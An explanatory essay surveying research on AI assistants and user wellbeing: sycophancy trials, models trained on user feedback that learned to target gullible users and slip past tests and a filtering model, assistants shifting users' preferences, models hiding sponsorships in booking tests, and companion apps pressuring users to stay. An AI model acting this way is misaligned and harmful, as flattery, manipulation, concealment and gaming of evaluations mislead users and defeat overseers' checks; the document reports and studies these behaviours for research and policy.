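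In those runs, every user rewarded bad behaviour, which is unrealistic for conversations resembling therapy. So the researchers reran these conversations with only 2% of users rewarding it. The model learned to recognise those users from hints in their background, such as signs that they were gullible or relied heavily on the chatbot. It encouraged only them and gave everyone else sensible advice.

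Targeting of this kind is hard to detect. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language barely detected the change even when all the users rewarded bad behaviour, and did not detect it at all when only 2% did. General tests contain few of the cues that trigger the behaviour, and averaging the results hides the cases they do catch.

The obvious fixes helped only somewhat. Adding ordinary safety examples, up to three quarters of the training data, improved the model's test scores but did little to stop the harmful encouragement. Using a second model to discard harmful conversations before training stopped the lies in the booking case, but the model then learned to talk people out of their trips, which the second model was less likely to detect.

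Williams and colleagues had a trained model write out its reasoning before it replied, and the model almost always justified its harmful advice by appealing to the user's wellbeing. An assistant can therefore write at length about what is good for someone while doing what earns a thumbs-up. This doesn't show that the model was trying to help, because written reasoning may not reflect what produces a reply.

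These experiments used small models that are now old, and involved no real people. Developers also normally combine thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings with other signals. However, larger models from Google's Gemma family, with up to 27 billion parameters, learned similar behaviour. Williams and colleagues expect stronger training methods to make the problem worse, which is plausible, but the experiments did not test it.

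The experiment also points to a risk in letting Maya grade her own assistant, even though this would address the complaint that she is almost never the grader in preference training. An assistant she scores can learn tricks that work on her in particular, whereas a model usually has no information about the paid rater who will score it, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general.

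### What sycophancy does to people

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how common sycophancy is before studying its effects on real users. Across eleven leading models, AI affirmed what users had done or planned to do 49% more often than people did. Some of the test cases came from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. In 2,000 posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time on average.

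Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, people imagined being in such a quarrel and read a reply that either affirmed or criticised what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic or a critical model over eight turns.

| Experiment | How far in the right people felt after sycophantic replies | Willingness to make amends |
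|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, warm or machine-like style | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined quarrel, reply labelled human or AI | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Real quarrel, live chat | 25% higher | 10% lower |

The effect also appeared in the letters people wrote to the other person in the quarrel. After critical replies, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% after sycophantic ones. One reason may be that the sycophantic replies mentioned the other person less.

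People nonetheless rated the sycophantic replies 9–15% higher for quality and said they were more likely to come back. Anyone choosing between the two models by ratings or return visits would therefore pick the one that left people surer of themselves and less inclined to apologise. (Such a developer may also have commercial reasons for being content with that choice.)

People who believed that the reply came from a machine trusted it less, but it swayed them just as much. Many participants described the sycophantic model as fair or objective. Stanford (2026) suggests that they missed the flattery because the models rarely said outright that a user was right, and instead used neutral, academic-sounding language. For instance, when a user had pretended to his girlfriend for two years that he was unemployed, the model called this "unconventional" and attributed it to a genuine wish to understand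 the relationship.

How much harm this does is less clear. The experiments measured people's judgements and intentions after one exchange, not how their relationships turned out. In the live chats, nobody knew who had been at fault, and some participants may have been right not to apologise. The comparison also left out neutral replies, because people tended to read them as agreement. Part of the difference could therefore come from criticism making people more contrite, rather than from sycophancy making them less so.

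Critics have also questioned what the models should be compared with. A letter in *Science*, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, accepts that the experiments establish a causal effect but raises questions about method and interpretation. In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response*, Cheng and colleagues concede that any single human baseline is imperfect, because people use the same assistant as an adviser, an editor and a neutral outsider. Maya, for example, would expect more disagreement from an outsider than from someone helping her with a cover letter.

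### Three weeks of agreement

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, included a neutral option and followed people for longer. They recruited 1,400 US adults, matched to the census on age, gender and ethnicity, and analysed data from 1,364. About a quarter had no AI conversations. The others had twelve conversations over three weeks with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o. They discussed topics where agreement could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

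After each conversation, people who used the sycophantic version felt better and more understood than people who used the neutral one. Over the three weeks, however, they were less satisfied with their real social lives (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). When they wanted personal advice, they also favored friends and family over the assistant by 0.37 points less than the neutral group did.

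As with Maya's ten hours, the most readily available measure improved while friendship suffered. But the assistant had not taken time away from friends, since people with the sycophantic version spent no less time with others. Ibrahim and colleagues think it had raised the standard by which people judged their friends. The neutral group felt better understood by people than by the assistant by 0.56 points, compared with 0.13 points in the sycophantic group. An assistant that monitored only Maya's calendar would miss a change like this.

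The effects are small, and social satisfaction was an exploratory measure, so the findings need to be replicated. General mood didn't differ between the groups, in line with other trials of similar length. A hedonist could fairly say that the sycophantic assistant had done no harm so far. If wellbeing is instead a list of objective goods that includes friendship, the assistant may have done some harm, though people can feel less satisfied with their friends without having worse friendships.

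Ibrahim and colleagues found no sign that discussing a conflict with a sycophantic assistant made people think worse of the others involved, which was another possible explanation for the lower satisfaction. In a separate study of 1,099 people, those who had a single conversation about a conflict with the sycophantic version didn't blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than those who used the neutral one.

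Offering people a choice of styles doesn't look like a solution. Another 500 people tried all three versions without labels, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. They said this was because it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. They were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

### An extreme case

The evidence on extremes comes from individual cases, because no ethics board would let researchers test how far this can go. One of the best documented cases is Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter near Toronto. Kashmir Hill and Dylan Freedman reported it in The New York Times in August 2025, after reading the full transcript.

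Brooks began by asking ChatGPT about pi. Over the next three weeks he spent about 300 hours talking to it, and it persuaded him that he had discovered a new kind of mathematics, powerful enough to break the encryption that protects online payments. He asked it more than fifty times whether this was real, and it kept reassuring him. He started warning government agencies. He stopped believing in the discovery when he described it to Google's Gemini, which replied that it was almost certainly false.

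We can't tell from one case how common such episodes are, and most people who ask a chatbot about pi get an ordinary answer. But Brooks sensibly asked whether he was deluded, and the system he asked was the one misleading him. The conversations took place in May 2025, after OpenAI had withdrawn its April update, so going back to the earlier version had not removed the problem.

### Making an assistant less sycophantic

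Developers can reduce sycophancy by training against it directly. In the guidance conversations that Anthropic examined, sycophancy was less common in conversations about relationships than in those about spirituality (25% against 38%), but relationships accounted for more cases, so the company chose to work on relationships.

Anthropic first looked for what triggered the sycophancy. Users pushed back against Claude in 21% of relationship conversations, compared with an average of 15% in other areas. Across all areas, the rate of sycophancy was 18% when users pushed back, twice the rate when they didn't. Some users criticised Claude's first assessment, and others supplied a lot of detail from their own side. Anthropic turned these patterns into the artificial scenarios described earlier, which it used in training its next models.

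Anthropic tested the result by having the new models continue real conversations in which older versions had been sycophantic, as if the earlier replies were their own. This is a hard test, because Claude tends to stay consistent with what it has already written. On relationship guidance, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as its predecessor, Opus 4.6. The rate also fell in areas that the new scenarios didn't cover.

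In one conversation, a user asked whether their text messages seemed anxious and clingy. An older model, Sonnet 4.6, changed its answer when the user objected. Opus 4.7 replied that the messages were not clingy but pointed out that the user had been describing anxious thoughts throughout the conversation.

Anthropic can't say how much of the improvement the new scenarios caused. It cautions that many things change between models, and that it had no comparison model trained without those scenarios. The test conversations came from people who chose to submit them as feedback, so the halving doesn't show how often Opus 4.7 flatters people in ordinary use.

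A low rate of sycophancy is also a proxy. An assistant could reach zero by contradicting everyone, including people who are right. If Maya has thought her decision through, an assistant trained to resist her would serve her no better than one trained to agree. Still, this is a better proxy than thumbs-up ratings because it prompts the grader to consider whether the facts justify the agreement.

### When the assistant changes what the user wants

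So far, the assistant has served Maya badly, but what she wants hasn't changed. A developer might hope to fix the problem by measuring everything she cares about, including friendship, and updating the measure whenever she changes her mind. The measure would then no longer leave out friendship, but the assistant could also raise its score by changing what she wants.

In the last row of the table, Maya spends all ten hours on her mood and none with friends. By her original standards, that week is worth 3.16. If a year of conversations convinced her that friends are overrated and that mood matters twice as much as she used to think, she would rate the same week at 2 × √10, or about 6.3, which is higher than any week could have scored before. The measure would be up to date and complete, and her score would look excellent. Her case would resemble Heathwood's example of the billionaire with the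 pill, except that the change would happen over a year and nobody would offer her the choice.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) formalizes the problem. The usual mathematical model of an AI system has a set of situations, a set of actions, rules for how actions lead from one situation to another, and one fixed function that scores the results. The paper replaces that function with a separate one for each state of mind the person could be in, so the same events are scored differently depending on the person's state of mind. The system's actions can change that state of mind.

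An assistant should follow a plan that is best according to every state of mind the person could reach, but often no such plan exists. In the paper's simplest example, a system can show Bob a conspiracy theory each day. Bob now scores seeing one at −100, but seeing it would make him a believer who scores each further one at +100. A system that adds up his scores gets a total of −100 after one day, 0 after two, +100 after three and +800 after ten. So any such system that plans at least three days ahead will convert him, although he would have refused at the start.

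Carroll and colleagues give two objections to letting the original Bob decide. First, people can start out with bad preferences too. If Bob already believes the conspiracy theories when the assistant first learns what he wants, an assistant that follows those initial preferences will keep feeding them to him, and will try to restore his belief if he begins to doubt. Second, people may be wrong about what they will like. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek's great ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. An assistant that followed his original ambition would encourage him to become a poet and to remain one even though he was miserable.

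If an assistant has shaped a user's later views, the user's later approval is weak evidence that the assistant helped, even though people often trust hindsight because it draws on experience. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who has health problems and asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. An assistant trained to maximise her later satisfaction might learn to soothe her worries rather than urge her to eat well, because that satisfies her more. Alice ends up eating badly and is sincerely content, though her earlier self would be horrified.

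We also can't tell from the mathematics which self to trust. A teenager who is bored by music lessons and later loves playing could have the same scores as Bob, but in the teenager's case the influence can look welcome. The cases differ in whether the change was good, which the scores don't measure.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules that an assistant could follow.

| What the assistant tries to satisfy | What can go wrong |
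|---|---|
| The wants the person has at each moment | It gains by changing them early, as with Bob |
| The wants they end up with | It may do anything that produces a contented final self |
| The wants they began with | It locks in early mistakes, or makes Derek a poet |
| The wants they would have had without it | It can't help them improve on these, and may still push Derek |
| The wants of each moment, with all influence forbidden | It may be able to do almost nothing |
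| Only the wants that its very next action affects | It is less capable, and may still use tricks that work at once |
| One set of wants chosen as the correct one | Somebody has to choose it |
| Every self the person could become, all of whom must be at least as well off as without it | It may be able to do almost nothing |

The last rule is the strictest, allowing influence only when no possible self would object. A reading lesson might pass, but in Bob's case only leaving him alone does. Carroll and colleagues accept that the rule is often too cautious to be useful, and suggest that where no action passes, developers should ask whether to build the system at all.

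They interpret standard preference training as close to the second rule, because raters judge a reply after reading it, when it may already have influenced them. That would make sycophancy a mild form of the same failure. The comparison depends on simplifying how training works, but it fits Ibrahim and colleagues' trial quite well. After three weeks, people with the sycophantic assistant were more inclined to take their personal problems to it, so flattering them would have raised the score of an assistant judged on that inclination.

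Making the assistant more short-sighted does not reliably solve the problem. If it considers only its next reply, it has no reason to begin a slow campaign like the one on Maya, but it may rely on clickbait because it ignores the trust it will lose. Planning further ahead gives it less reason to use clickbait but more reason to begin a slow campaign.

Carroll and colleagues also admit a gap in their model. It lets each self score events, but a person can't state directly which changes of mind they would welcome. Maya might be happy for an assistant to make her keener on exercise but object if it made her care less about her father. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) takes up preferences about how one's wants change, including the preference that no system should shift them too far or too fast. The paper compares what a person would want after dealing with the assistant with what they would want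 under some baseline, such as life without the assistant. It limits both the total difference over a period and the shift in any single step.

This is more practical than forbidding influence, since an assistant could stay within its allowance and still be useful. It would also have ruled out Bob's overnight conversion. But the allowance measures the size of a change, not whether the change is good. Helping someone out of a gambling habit could use up as much of it as talking them into one. *Constructive Alignment* says that large shifts are most worrying when they leave the person worse off, and judging that again requires a view of what is good for them.

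Carroll and colleagues find it somewhat encouraging that people can help friends whose wants are changing without a theory of which self to obey. A friend who noticed Maya losing interest in everyone else would probably mention it. To notice its own part in the change, an assistant would need to know how much her interest in her friends would have declined anyway, since many people drift away from their friends in their thirties without using an assistant. A trial like Ibrahim and colleagues' can estimate the average shift across a thousand people, but it can't show how Maya herself would have changed over the year without an assistant.

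## Whose interests win when the developer profits from the user?

An assistant can go wrong even when its developer only wants to help. But developers also need revenue, and some ways of earning it bring in more when the user does worse. Economists call this a principal-agent problem, in which a principal hires an agent whose work it can't fully check and who has interests of its own. For example, a homeowner can't see under the tiles, so a roofer can charge for repairs that the roof didn't need.

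Maya is the principal, and her agent is the developer, which acts through the assistant. She can check that the assistant booked the right train, but not whether the three flats it suggested were the best of the forty it looked at, or whether a disinterested adviser would have told her to stay where she is. The developer can also learn from millions of conversations what persuades people like her, while she sees only her own.

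### What each source of revenue rewards

According to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), the company earns money from consumer subscriptions, business customers, usage-based fees and advertising. Other companies take commissions on purchases or sell AI companions.

| Source of revenue | What earns the developer more | When that is bad for the user |
|---|---|---|
| Flat subscription | Renewals, and replies that cost little to produce | She renews because she no longer trusts her own judgement |
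| Charges by use | Longer answers and more steps | A short answer would have done |
| Advertising | Conversations in which people might buy something | She would be better off buying nothing |
| Commission | Purchases, especially expensive ones | A cheaper option is just as good |
| Companion product | Attachment, long sessions and paid extras | She wants to stop, or needs other company |

Suppose one removal firm would charge Maya £1,200 and pay the developer a 10% commission, while another would do the same job for £700 and pay the developer nothing. If the assistant recommends the first firm and Maya hires it, the developer earns £120 and she pays £500 more.

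*AI loyalty* (Aguirre, Dempsey and colleagues, 2020) argues that conflicts like this arise when revenue depends on how the assistant operates, and disappear when it depends only on whether people use the assistant, as with a subscription or an assistant that comes with a phone. This is right about the removal firms, but a little optimistic about subscriptions. A company that charges a flat monthly price has no reason to keep Maya talking, since every reply costs it money, but it could still profit from making her feel that she couldn't manage without the assistant.

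### When the profitable measure is also defensible

A developer can choose a profitable measure of wellbeing in good faith, because people disagree about what wellbeing is and most profitable measures fit some respectable theory of it. A company that counts return visits can say that people come back to what they want, which is roughly a desire theory of wellbeing. The developer of a companion app can point out that its users enjoy themselves, and a company that earns commissions on evening classes can say that knowledge is good for everyone.

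A change to Maya's assistant might make people return more often but leave them slightly less satisfied with their friends. Staff who sincerely believe that adults know what is good for them will approve the change because people return more often. They may be right, and no experiment could prove them wrong, because the dispute is partly about values. But if the company would have examined the effect on friendships more closely had return visits lost it money, its revenue has influenced which theory of wellbeing it uses.

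Sincerity is therefore weak evidence that a developer is serving its users. A better test is whether the company ever acts on a measure that costs it money. OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that users had seemed to like, which is some evidence in its favour, although the bad publicity also gave it a commercial reason to do so.

### How advertising in ChatGPT works

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reported that by late October, ads were available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had used them. Ad revenue had reached an annual rate of $1 billion by the end of August.

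OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* sets out the current rules. Adults on the Free plan and the low-cost Go plan may see labelled ads below a reply, and people on more expensive plans see none. Free users can also turn ads off if they accept fewer messages and features. OpenAI doesn't place ads near conversations about personal health, mental health or politics, and it doesn't show conversations to advertisers.

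ChatGPT's ad system selects ads based on the conversation, each ad's expected relevance and results, and how much advertisers bid. It can also use past chats and saved memories if the user has left personalisation on. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) describes a language model that interprets the user's intent over several turns of conversation. Advertisers can send OpenAI data about resulting purchases, according to *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026).

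OpenAI promises that ads do not influence answers. The ads run on separate systems, and the model that talks to the user can't see an ad unless the user shares it. If the company keeps this promise, nobody is paying OpenAI to have ChatGPT recommend the £1,200 removal firm. But Maya has to take this on trust, because she never sees the reply she would have received from a company that sold no ads.

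Ads can also give Maya a one-sided picture of her options, even if advertisers don't influence the assistant's answers. When she asks whether to move, removal firms, letting agents and airlines all have a reason to bid for the space below the reply, but hardly anyone makes money if she stays and sees her father on Saturdays.

OpenAI is still changing how ads work in ChatGPT. When the test began, OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) said that the most relevant ad would appear first, but the current rules also weigh advertisers' bids. In September, OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced a test of "Sponsored Agents", which lets people who click on an ad chat with an agent sponsored by the business. The agent's job is to serve the business, but some users may trust it as much as they trust ChatGPT.

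### What models do when a sponsor is in their instructions

A developer could instead put the sponsor into the assistant's instructions. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this by having 23 models act as booking assistants for a company that earned commission from certain airlines. They suggested but did not require that the models favour those airlines. When the user asked for a flight, the model had to choose between a sponsored one and a similar one at about half the price. Eighteen of the 23 recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time.

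In another test, the user had already chosen an airline that wasn't a sponsor. The models often brought up a sponsored flight anyway, and on average they failed to disclose the sponsorship in 65% of those cases.

| Model | Recommended the more expensive sponsored flight | Hid the sponsorship when bringing up a sponsored flight |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | 37% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 89% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 70% |
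| Claude 4.5 Opus | 28% | 98% |

Of these four models, Claude 4.5 Opus was the least likely to recommend the expensive flight and the most likely to hide the sponsorship. A single score for loyalty would therefore be misleading. Wu and colleagues found no false statements about the flights themselves, so checking the facts in a reply wouldn't have revealed the problem.

The models also recommended the sponsored flight more often to users who seemed well off (64%) than to those who seemed poor (49%). This makes some sense because an extra $700 is 7% of the wealth of someone with $10,000 and only 0.35% for someone with $200,000, but the richer user still gets nothing for the extra money.

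Telling a model to consider only the customer often helped, but in most cases it made GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini recommend the sponsored flight more often, sometimes over 90% of the time.

In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated the tests on two older OpenAI models and ten models whose weights anyone can download. The OpenAI models recommended the sponsored flight 53% of the time, and the other ten did so 47% of the time. When the user was in financial distress and the sponsors were payday lenders, which make short-term loans at very high interest, the OpenAI models promoted a lender in all 200 trials and the others did so in 96% of theirs.

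These figures depend on how researchers grade the replies. In Maier and colleagues' first attempt, models seemed to hide sponsorship only 3% of the time, because the grading program also read the models' private reasoning and counted the word "sponsoring" there as disclosure to the user.

The tests show that most models will largely comply if a developer decides to use them this way, so users are relying mainly on the developer's restraint. The tests aren't evidence that any current assistant is secretly selling flights. The models were doing what the operator suggested, as a salesperson in a shop would, and ChatGPT's ads don't work this way.

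Maier and colleagues also found an easy defence. When the user first asked for a neutral comparison table, sponsored recommendations fell to 1% for the ten downloadable models and to zero for the two from OpenAI. A table works well for flights because everyone agrees on the columns, such as price and duration. A table for Maya's move would need columns for salary, friends and her father, and somebody would have to decide how much each counts. Comparing payday lenders also doesn't help someone who shouldn't borrow from any of them.

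### Can people tell?

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested how well sponsored advice persuades people. They had 2,012 people who regularly read e-books choose one to receive, using either a search page or a chatbot running on one of five leading models. They had randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored, so these were no better suited to the readers than the rest.

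| How the shop promoted sponsored books | Readers who chose one | Accuracy in spotting them |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

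The last column shows what share of the books readers suspected of being sponsored really were, counting readers who noticed nothing as zero. Compared with the search page, persuasion nearly tripled the share of readers who chose a sponsored book. That share was only slightly lower with labels, and the difference could be due to chance.

It is harder to say whether the persuaded readers were worse off. When the researchers offered them a dollar for the book, they were about as likely to keep the book as readers who had used the search page. After learning which books were sponsored, only about 5% more of them took the money. A company could cite this as evidence that its customers got what they wanted, and a desire theorist might agree. But the chatbot had helped create the desire, and readers who used it were no more confident than the others that the book suited them. Little is at stake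 with a free e-book, but much more would be if a chatbot could steer Maya's choice of city as easily.

### Companions that won't say goodbye

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied how six popular companion apps respond when a user tries to leave. They had a language model play the user, chat briefly with each app and then say goodbye, 200 times per app. Two of the researchers judged whether each reply put emotional pressure on the user to stay.

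| App | Goodbyes met with emotional pressure |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The average was 37% for the five apps other than Flourish. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Other replies hinted at a secret or a selfie, claimed that the companion would suffer, or described it grabbing the user by the arm. These replies came after only four exchanges, so they weren't a response to a long relationship.

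Flourish is a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose as well as a profit motive. It was the only one of the six apps that sold no premium extras at the time. This fits the idea that revenue shapes behaviour, but Flourish is only one app. The audit also can't show that anyone at the other companies designed these replies. Their models might have learned clinginess from romantic fiction, and a company that saw sessions lengthen would have had little reason to remove it.

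To test whether the pressure works, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 people chat with a companion for 15 minutes, say goodbye, and leave whenever they liked. When the companion replied with a polite farewell, people stayed another 16 seconds and sent 0.23 messages on average. When it replied "before you go, I want to say one more thing", they stayed 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. The other tactics were less effective, but all kept people longer than the polite farewell.

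Curiosity and anger, not enjoyment, explained the extra engagement. The researchers also read 250 of the conversations in which people had kept writing after a manipulative reply. In about three quarters of them, people repeated that they wanted to leave, often politely. The theories of wellbeing largely agree that the extra time didn't benefit these people, because it wasn't more fun, most of them didn't want it, and being manipulated is on Parfit's list of bad things. Yet a company that measured only engagement would have recorded a large improvement.

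### Would competition protect users?

The best argument against these worries is that users will leave a developer that treats them badly. Subscribers can cancel every month, and good rivals are often free. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) found that 55–60% of paying users would change their behaviour if the price rose by 25%. Companies also have reputations to protect, and those that charge by subscription should earn more if their assistant is still useful in a year's time.

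Some evidence suggests that a developer could make loyalty to users a selling point. In De Freitas and colleagues' last experiment, manipulative goodbyes made people more inclined to quit the app and criticise it to others. Models also differed widely in Wu and colleagues' tests.

But competition can only discourage tactics that users notice. Needy and coercive messages damaged goodwill toward the companies most, while hinting that there was one more thing to say kept people longest. A company that learned from both results would drop the needy and coercive messages and keep the hints. Similarly, most readers in Salvi and colleagues' study never noticed the persuasion, and in the sycophancy experiments described earlier, people preferred the assistant that flattered them. OpenAI reported in March 2026 that ads had had no impact on its measures of consumer trust. We would expect that result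 if the ads were harmless, but also if they did harm that people didn't notice.

Price competition can even make the conflict worse. If people leave when subscriptions get more expensive, a company has more reason to earn money from advertisers instead.

So competition probably works well for tasks with quick, visible results. If the assistant gets a spreadsheet wrong, Maya finds out that afternoon and can switch, but she may never know if it nudges her towards the wrong city.

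### Loyalty as a duty

Doctors, lawyers and some financial advisers also know far more than the people they serve. The law makes them fiduciaries instead of relying on competition alone to protect their clients. They must put the client's interests ahead of their own and handle any conflict between the two openly. A lawyer, for example, can't secretly take money from the other side, even if the advice turns out to be good.

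Aguirre and colleagues proposed a similar standard for AI in 2020. They call a system loyal to the degree that its design minimises conflicts of interest, makes the remaining ones transparent, and puts the user's interests first. The developer should remove clear conflicts, such as payments for recommendations, and prominently disclose any that remain. It should also disclose the system's goals and ideally let the user adjust trade-offs, such as price against privacy. The system should explain its decisions and share personal data only with good reason.

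A duty of loyalty would have to bind the assistant's developer, because the developer has revenue to protect. This is true even if, as some suggest, the assistant itself could be more loyal than any human professional because it has no salary or pride at stake.

Aguirre and colleagues doubt that disclosure is enough, since companies tend to bury it in terms that nobody reads or repeat it until people stop noticing, as with cookie notices. Salvi and colleagues' results with labels support this doubt. Disclosure is also harder when there is no separate ad to label. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (2026) points out that a commercial instruction can change which products an assistant mentions and how it describes them, in its usual voice. Models can also steer people without any sponsor. *Advising or Convincing?* (2026) found that models move users who disagree with them towards the models' own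 positions, often without saying so. The paper still favours disclosure, because it lets other people measure this influence even if the user can't resist it.

Aguirre and colleagues acknowledge that if only subscribers get a loyal assistant, poorer users will get one with conflicts of interest. ChatGPT's free option without ads partly addresses this, but the service is more limited.

### A duty when the interests are in dispute

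A duty to act in Maya's best interests seems to require knowing what they are. Aguirre and colleagues recognize this problem and suggest that the law could treat clear disloyalty, such as a poor recommendation that earns the developer a kickback, separately from cases where the user's interests are uncertain.

This distinction is useful because people can recognise disloyalty without agreeing on a theory of wellbeing. We can ask whether the assistant would have given the same advice if the developer had nothing to gain. A hedonist and a list theorist may disagree about whether Maya should move, but they can agree that a letting agent's commission shouldn't decide it. An auditor can test for disloyalty by changing which firms pay commission and checking whether the recommendations change, much as Wu and colleagues did by picking the sponsoring airlines at random.

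The test won't detect a developer that chose a profitable theory of wellbeing in good faith. An assistant trained to maximise return visits might give Maya the same advice whether or not its developer earned anything from that conversation, because the bias comes from its training. A serious duty of loyalty would therefore also apply to the choice of measure. The developer would have to justify the measure without citing revenue and regularly check it against others that could embarrass the company, such as whether heavy users are losing touch with their friends.

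Aguirre and colleagues' proposal has a weakness here, because they say a loyal system should ideally learn its user's values from revealed preferences. If Maya's assistant learned her values from her 1 a.m. chats, it could keep her up every night and still count as loyal.

Human professionals also face disputes about what is in someone's interests, and they handle them partly by dividing the decision. A surgeon must explain the risks of an operation honestly, and the patient can then refuse it even if the surgeon thinks it would help. In Maya's case, the assistant would tell her what she stands to lose under each plan, say which considerations it finds weightiest and why, and leave the choice to her. This would prevent the developer from deciding in its own favour without her knowledge, though it wouldn't settle what is best for her.

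Loyalty to the user can also go too far. Aguirre and colleagues discuss an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a user accidentally books dinner with both his wife and a visiting secretary-general, and his assistant solves the problem by delaying the secretary-general's plane. They reply that a loyal assistant should give other people the weight its user would give them, with a minimum weight that the user can't remove.

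### What the law requires now

No general duty of loyalty applies to AI assistants in the United States, but several states have passed laws on companion chatbots. *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* (Mills, 2026) lists laws in California, New York and Connecticut. California's law lets people who have been harmed sue the company directly. As passed in 2025, the California and New York laws mainly require companies to tell users they are talking to a machine and to respond properly when someone mentions suicide. These protections are valuable, but a chatbot could comply with both laws and still pressure its users to stay when they try to leave.

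Italy fined Replika €5 million under data protection law, partly for inadequate age checks. Mills also reports a complaint to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, and settlements in five wrongful-death cases involving companion platforms.

The FTC opened a wider investigation of AI companies in the summer of 2026. It confirmed this on 30 September, a day after technology leaders signed a self-regulatory accord at the White House (Ruberry, 2026, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*). By mid-October the agency had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, and it reportedly wants documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). Nothing public suggests that sponsored advice is a focus. Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer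 Risks* (2026) stresses that an investigation is not a finding of wrongdoing.

The law behind the investigation still matters here because it bans both deceptive and unfair business practices. The ban on deception is easier to apply to assistants. Wu and colleagues note that the FTC already treats it as deceptive to present a ranking as objective when payments determine the order. By the same reasoning, regulators could hold OpenAI to its promise that ads don't influence answers. If the promise turned out to be false, they wouldn't need a theory of wellbeing to show that the company had misled people.

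Unfairness covers more but is harder to prove. The agency must show a substantial injury that consumers couldn't reasonably avoid and that other benefits don't outweigh. A court can add up the debt from a payday loan, but it is much less clear how it should count an extra 80 seconds of unwanted conversation each night, or a friendship that someone let lapse because an AI companion was easier.

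## Do people's lives go better when they use assistants?

Researchers can check whether people who use assistants end up lonelier or less happy than they would have been without them. Nobody can observe the same person's year both with and without an assistant, so researchers compare groups of people assigned at random.

In most of the trials below, every group talked to a chatbot, and the groups differed in how it behaved or what they discussed. These trials can show whether one kind of conversation is better for people than another, but not whether people are better off with an assistant than without one.

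### Advice that people follow

The trial closest to Maya's situation comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 UK adults, broadly representative of the population, talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Eight groups discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, and a ninth, the control group, talked about a hobby or interest. The eight groups covered every combination of whether the model's instructions stressed safety, whether the instructions called for concrete steps, and whether the model had access to the person's demographic details and questionnaire answers.

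Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of people in the advice groups said they had followed the advice. In the hobby group, where the chatbot also made suggestions, 59.5% said they had followed them. Within the advice groups, giving the model personal details raised the share from 73.6% to 77.7%, and the other two choices made no clear difference. People were about as likely to follow high-stakes advice as trivial advice. Even among those who rated their problem as very severe, 62% followed the advice.

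Little of the advice was bad by professional standards. A filter trained on experts' ratings checked every reply before the participant saw it, and the researchers later judged that 0.09% of replies might have been harmful. Without the filter, 22 of the 2,302 people would have seen at least one such reply. The filter could catch dangerous advice about a medicine, though it could not catch a plan that sounded sensible but was wrong for the person who asked.

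Luettgau and colleagues measured wellbeing by giving people about ten questionnaires before the conversation, straight after it and at the follow-up. The questionnaires covered depression, anxiety, sleep, physical symptoms, mood, social life, feelings about work and general wellbeing, and the researchers combined the answers into one score.

| Comparison | Randomised? | Straight after | Two to three weeks later |
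|---|---|---|---|
| Personal advice against hobby chat | Yes | 0.09 lower | 0.02 lower, not distinguishable from zero |
| Personalised advice against hobby chat | Yes | 0.07 lower | No difference |
| Followed personal advice against ignored it | No | 0.05 higher | 0.11 higher |
| Followed hobby advice against ignored it | No | 0.13 higher | 0.17 higher |

People who talked about a problem were slightly worse off that day than people who talked about a hobby, but the difference then disappeared. At the follow-up, personalised advice did slightly better than unpersonalised advice (by 0.05) but only matched the hobby chat. When the researchers asked directly whether the advice had made people feel better, the advice and hobby groups gave similar answers. In every group, about 6–8% of people became noticeably more depressed or anxious, so the averages don't seem to hide a group that the advice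 harmed.

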